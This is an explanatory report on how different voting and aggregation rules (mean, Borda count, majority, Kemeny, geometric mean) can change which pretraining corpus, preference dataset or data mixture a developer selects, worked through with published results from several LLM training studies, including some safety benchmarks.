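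MADLAD-400 came first and HPLT 3.0 second under all three rules, so a developer who needed one corpus would have chosen MADLAD-400 in every case. The other two corpora had about the same average score. HPLT 2.0 was slightly ahead of FineWeb by average rank, and FineWeb was ahead by Borda count. The researchers call for further study of why MADLAD-400 came first, because it is older and smaller than HPLT 3.0.

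HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb swap places because the average rank and the Borda count used different votes. The average rank had one vote per language, based on averaged scores, while the Borda count started from individual tasks. The two methods always give the same order when they use the same votes, so the developer's decision about what counts as a vote can change the ranking.

The project computed the Borda count with Vote'n'Rank, the software that Rofin and colleagues released with their paper. It offers eight voting rules and three ways to treat groups of benchmarks. The user can give every benchmark one vote, give every group the same total weight, or rank the candidates within each group and then apply the rule again to the groups' rankings. The HPLT comparison used the third, with languages as the groups.

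Rofin and colleagues also checked whether their rules changed the winner on two leaderboards of language models. On GLUE, all five voting rules tested gave the same winner as the arithmetic mean. On SuperGLUE, three of the five, the Copeland, plurality and Dowdall rules, gave a different winner from the mean. Plurality counts only first places, while Dowdall gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The Borda count gave the same winner as the mean on both leaderboards.

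Average rank has also guided the choice of a filter for pretraining data. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested classifiers that pick well-structured, informative documents from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web collection. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the filtered text and compared the filters by average rank across all metrics and languages. Some filters were close variants, such as the same type of classifier trained on two versions of the example documents. Adding or removing such variants can change which filter has the best average rank, for the same reason that adding D changes the Borda winner.

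### Five preference datasets

Djuhera and colleagues published every score from their comparison of five preference datasets, so anyone can apply other rules to them. The next table shows the results for their Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B models. The means are theirs, and the Borda counts and majority results are this report's calculations. When two datasets tie on a benchmark, each gets half a Borda point.

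| Candidate dataset | Llama: mean | Llama: Borda | Llama: rivals beaten by majority | Qwen: mean | Qwen: Borda | Qwen: rivals beaten by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 45.5 | 4 | 59.56 | 44.5 | 4 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 32.5 | 3 | 58.52 | 29 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 26 | 2 | 58.39 | 37.5 | 3 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 19 | 1 | 57.02 | 12 | 0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 17 | 0 | 58.11 | 17 | 1 |

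TuluDPO ranks first under all three rules on both models. The majority verdicts contain no cycle, so the Kemeny ranking matches the majority ranking. On Llama, all the rules give the same full ranking.

On Qwen, the rules produce different second places. ORPO has the higher mean, but UltraFeedback has the higher Borda count and beats ORPO on nine of the 14 benchmarks. Most of UltraFeedback's leads are under one point, while ORPO leads by more than two points on both maths benchmarks and on HumanEval. If the developer couldn't use TuluDPO because of its licence, they would choose ORPO by the mean and UltraFeedback by either of the other rules. The means differ by only 0.13 points, so a second training run could easily reverse their order.

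Applying the same calculation to the published scores for Apertus 8B, OLMo 2 7B, SmolLM3 3B and Instella 3B again puts TuluDPO first by mean, Borda count and majority. Second place on Apertus depends on the rule, because the dataset ranked second by mean and Borda count does worse than its closest rival on eight benchmarks and better on six.

For those four models, the paper's summary table swaps the averages that the detailed table gives for ORPO and UltraFeedback, apparently because of a copying error. On SmolLM3, the two averages are 49.55 and 45.69, so the swap affects second place more than the choice of rule does. The labels are therefore worth checking before reusing these results.

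### A large gain against many small losses

UltraMix, a new mixture from the same project, does produce a disagreement about the winner. Djuhera and colleagues built it from the five datasets, keeping pairs with well-written prompts in which an independent reward model also preferred the chosen answer. They compared the first version, which has 170,000 pairs, with TuluDPO.

On Llama, UltraMix has the higher mean, 54.16 against 53.96, but TuluDPO scores higher on nine of the 14 benchmarks. The developer would therefore keep UltraMix when choosing by mean and TuluDPO when choosing by majority. TuluDPO also wins the Borda count, 54.5 to 54, if the other four datasets stay in the comparison.

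UltraMix has the higher mean mainly because it leads by 4.7 points on TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, TuluDPO would have the higher mean, 53.74 to 53.60. UltraMix's other large lead is 4.2 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. TuluDPO leads on nine benchmarks, each by less than two points. UltraMix's position is similar to C's in the invented table.

Of the 14 benchmarks, TruthfulQA is also the closest to a safety benchmark, since none of them tests refusals, over-refusal or jailbreak resistance. But it may be a poor measure of safety. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming examples, gave the second-highest TruthfulQA score of the original five datasets on Llama but the lowest on Qwen, so a developer who used the score to judge safety would reach opposite conclusions about the dataset depending on the model.

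The researchers then looked at where the mixture's performance had dropped. They added 17,000 maths and coding pairs and later 3,000 pairs for following instructions and reasoning. On Llama, the final version beats TuluDPO on 13 benchmarks and trails by 0.03 points on HellaSwag. On Qwen, it beats TuluDPO on all 14, so TuluDPO is a dominated candidate.

Improving the mixture therefore settled a choice that the rules disagreed about. But the researchers revised it using scores on the same benchmarks, so part of its lead may not carry over to other tests. A developer who improves a dataset this way should make the final comparison on benchmarks not used for the revisions, as Dou and Yang did with MOSAIC.

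### The same winner under six rules

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) comes closer to measuring alignment. It tests whether a model reflects public values better if it learns from a representative group of people. The study uses PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers that also records the raters' age, religion, education and other characteristics.

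There were four versions of the training data. Full PRISM uses all the raters and treats them equally, except that those who supplied more comparisons count for more. US-Rep uses a subset that PRISM's creators marked as representative of the United States. Hard Panel uses 145 people drawn by a lottery that matches the US population on seven characteristics, much as organisers select a citizens' assembly. Soft Panel keeps the full data but weights each person by their chance of selection in that lottery.

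The researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on each version and compared the trained models with the original. The test used 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The researchers generated 40 questions for each principle and had GPT-5.2 rank the five models' answers to each question five times, for 15,000 rankings in total.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Average Borda points per ranking (maximum 4) |
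|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1.49 |

The Borda count, the Copeland rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the Plackett–Luce model, Kemeny aggregation and the Mallows model all gave this order. Models with one and three billion parameters produced the same order.

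The six results are less independent than they appear. The study's version of the Copeland score subtracts each candidate's losses from its wins across all the rankings, so it is the Borda count on a different scale. The Mallows model and Kemeny aggregation always agree. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same order as the Borda count when fitted to complete rankings, but the researchers fitted it to a smaller set of comparisons. All six rules are ordinal because the judge gave only rankings.

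The individual rankings still disagreed a great deal. The Hard Panel model beat the US-Rep model in 57.6% of comparisons and the Full PRISM model in 61.8%. The rules agreed because those majorities were consistent across thousands of similar questions. One judge cast all the votes using one kind of test, and there were no separate capability benchmarks for another version to specialise in. A developer with a few conflicting benchmarks has less reason to expect the rules to agree.

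Differences in dataset size could have affected the comparison. Every model received 3,538 training steps, so the smaller datasets repeated more often and changed the model's weights more. The researchers retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep models for fewer steps to make the changes about equal. The order stayed the same, and the gap between the two fell only from 0.34 to 0.32 Borda points. But they tested just one panel from the lottery, and another draw of 145 people might produce a different result.

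### Searching for a mixture with the geometric mean

The rule can also affect which candidates a developer creates. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) used a geometric mean to search for a mixture of preference data. Thomson is a family of models that the information company Thomson Reuters built by further training open Qwen models. Each candidate was a set of proportions for the available preference datasets, and testing one required training a model and running all the evaluations.

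To limit compute, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the scores of untested mixtures and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the researchers use these to choose which mixture to test next. The search began with a smaller Qwen model and moved to the large one as the range of candidate mixtures narrowed. Without further search, the small model's best mixture would have done worse on the large model than the researchers' hand-tuned mixture.

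They chose the geometric mean because it rises more when a weak skill improves than when a strong one improves by the same amount. A later stage of training would use reinforcement learning, which builds on what the model can already do, so they did not want any skill to be much weaker than the others. The final mixture had a geometric mean of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the hand-tuned mixture.

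These figures are hard to interpret by themselves. The researchers standardised the scores on each task, then added a constant to make them all positive, since a geometric mean cannot use negative numbers. The size of the constant can change which mixture scores higher, because a large one makes the geometric mean behave almost like an ordinary average. Suppose one mixture has standardised scores of −1 and 2 on two tasks, and another has 0.4 on both. After adding 2 to every score, the geometric means are 2.0 and 2.4, so the balanced mixture scores higher. After adding 20, they are 20.45 and 20.40, so the uneven mixture does.

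The winning mixture also had the highest arithmetic mean, including on tasks that the search had not used, so the researchers would have selected it under either rule from the mixtures they tried. A search guided by the arithmetic mean from the start might have tried different mixtures and found another winner.

Compared with the model before this stage of training, the model trained on the selected mixture scored 9.1% higher on multilingual tasks, 5.1% higher on reasoning and 4.5% higher on safety and values. It scored 2.9% lower on coding and 3.3% lower on writing. The researchers accepted these losses as a small trade-off, but a strict no-regression rule would have ruled out the mixture. A developer who cared mostly about coding could also reasonably reject it.

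### Choosing the examples within a dataset

Aggregation rules also help developers build the candidate datasets. To make a preference dataset, someone must decide which of several answers is best, and judges often disagree. When Djuhera and colleagues checked four of their five datasets with a separate reward model, its scores favored the answer marked as better in only about 70–80% of pairs.

Even a single language model judge can contradict itself by producing a cycle when it compares answers two at a time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, measured how often this happens. They generated ten answers to each question with a Llama 3 70B model and had other models compare them. GPT-4o's verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of the coding questions in HumanEval and 38% of the maths questions in MATH. Ten answers form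 120 groups of three, and a question is counted if even one group is inconsistent, so most of GPT-4o's verdicts on that question may still be consistent.

Their method, PGED, combines several judges and then removes the cycles:

1. Each judge compares the candidate answers to a prompt in pairs.
2. The program adds up the judges' verdicts and draws an arrow from one answer to another for each preference, with a weight for its strength.
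3. A greedy search puts the answers in an order that contradicts as little of the total weight as it can, and deletes the arrows that point the wrong way. This approximates a Kemeny ranking.
4. The program ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows, and the top answer goes into the training data.

To test the method on fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and generated eight answers to each with Qwen1.5-14B. PGED picked among the answers using three models of seven or eight billion parameters as judges. The alternatives were picking an answer at random, picking the longest, and using ContraSolver, an earlier method for resolving contradictory preferences, with a 72-billion-parameter judge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set of selected answers and measured its win rate on four sets of instructions, on a scale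 where the original model scores 50%.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval | LIMA | Koala | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.1% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Longest | 50.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 50.6% |
| ContraSolver | 51.1% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 50.8% |
| PGED | 53.5% | 60.8% | 65.9% | 52.5% |

PGED scored highest on all four tests, beating the next-best method by 1.6 to 2.4 points. The choice of examples mattered, since random selection made the model worse than the original on two of the tests. However, simply choosing the longest answer matched or beat ContraSolver on two tests and came close on the others.

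This experiment cannot separate the benefit of removing cycles from that of using three judges, because none of the alternatives combined the same judges in another way. A different experiment compared ways of combining the same three judges to choose the best of ten answers, without any training. Averaged over five benchmarks, majority voting scored 53.7, PGED without cycle removal 54.9, and the full method 57.0.

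They also ranked 30 finished models by combining their rankings on each question, then compared the combined ranking with AlpacaEval's. With PGED, the correlation was 0.77 when a pairwise majority rule combined the rankings and 0.71 when Kemeny aggregation did. Removing cycles raised the majority rule's correlation only from 0.75 to 0.77, so the choice of rule mattered more than removing cycles in this test. But the test ranked models rather than training data, and the fine-tuning experiment did not compare rules for choosing the data.

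### Evidence from safety data

None of these projects applied several rules to candidate datasets with separate safety and capability benchmarks, and no published study appears to have done so. The HPLT tasks originally included tests of truthfulness and of recognising toxic text, but a model can recognise toxic text and still produce it. The Thomson search included safety evaluations but reported the chosen mixture's effect on safety and values as one combined change.

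In the closest example, Xue and colleagues compared two sets of benign training data. The general examples from Alpaca did better on the three benchmarks of harmful requests, and the matched examples did better on the five benchmarks of benign requests. The choice between the two sets therefore depends on which rule is applied to these results.

| Rule | Benign data selected |
|---|---|
| Mean, majority or Borda count | Matched examples |
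| One vote each for harmful and benign requests | Tie |
| At most 5% successful attacks on SORRY-Bench | Alpaca |
| At most 10% of GSM8K problems refused | Matched examples |
| Both limits | Neither |

These two datasets differ in only one part of the training mixture, and there are more benign benchmarks than harmful ones. Even so, this is a real choice between safety datasets, and counting wins selects a different one than limiting successful attacks does. With only two candidates, no cycle can form and no third dataset can affect the order, so the example tests only some of the ways rules can disagree.

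In finished models, a single average can hide a conflict between safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues compared their largest Thomson model with the Qwen model it started from.

| Safety benchmark | Original Qwen model | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Average | 71.4 | 83.6 |

The average rises by 12 points, but all of the increase comes from political neutrality. The original model is better on the other two benchmarks, so it would win under majority rule. A developer worried mainly about deliberate misuse might prefer the original, while one building a news service might prefer Thomson. The scores reflect several stages of training, so the change in preference data alone cannot explain the difference.

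A direct test would need models trained from the same base model on several safety datasets, with repeated runs and separate scores for harmful requests, benign requests, jailbreaks and capability. DataDecide has repeated runs but measures only capability, while MOSAIC measures safety but trained on each mixture only once. Researchers who already have suitable models could supply much of the missing data without further training by running the missing benchmarks and publishing every score, so that anyone could apply all the rules to the same scores.
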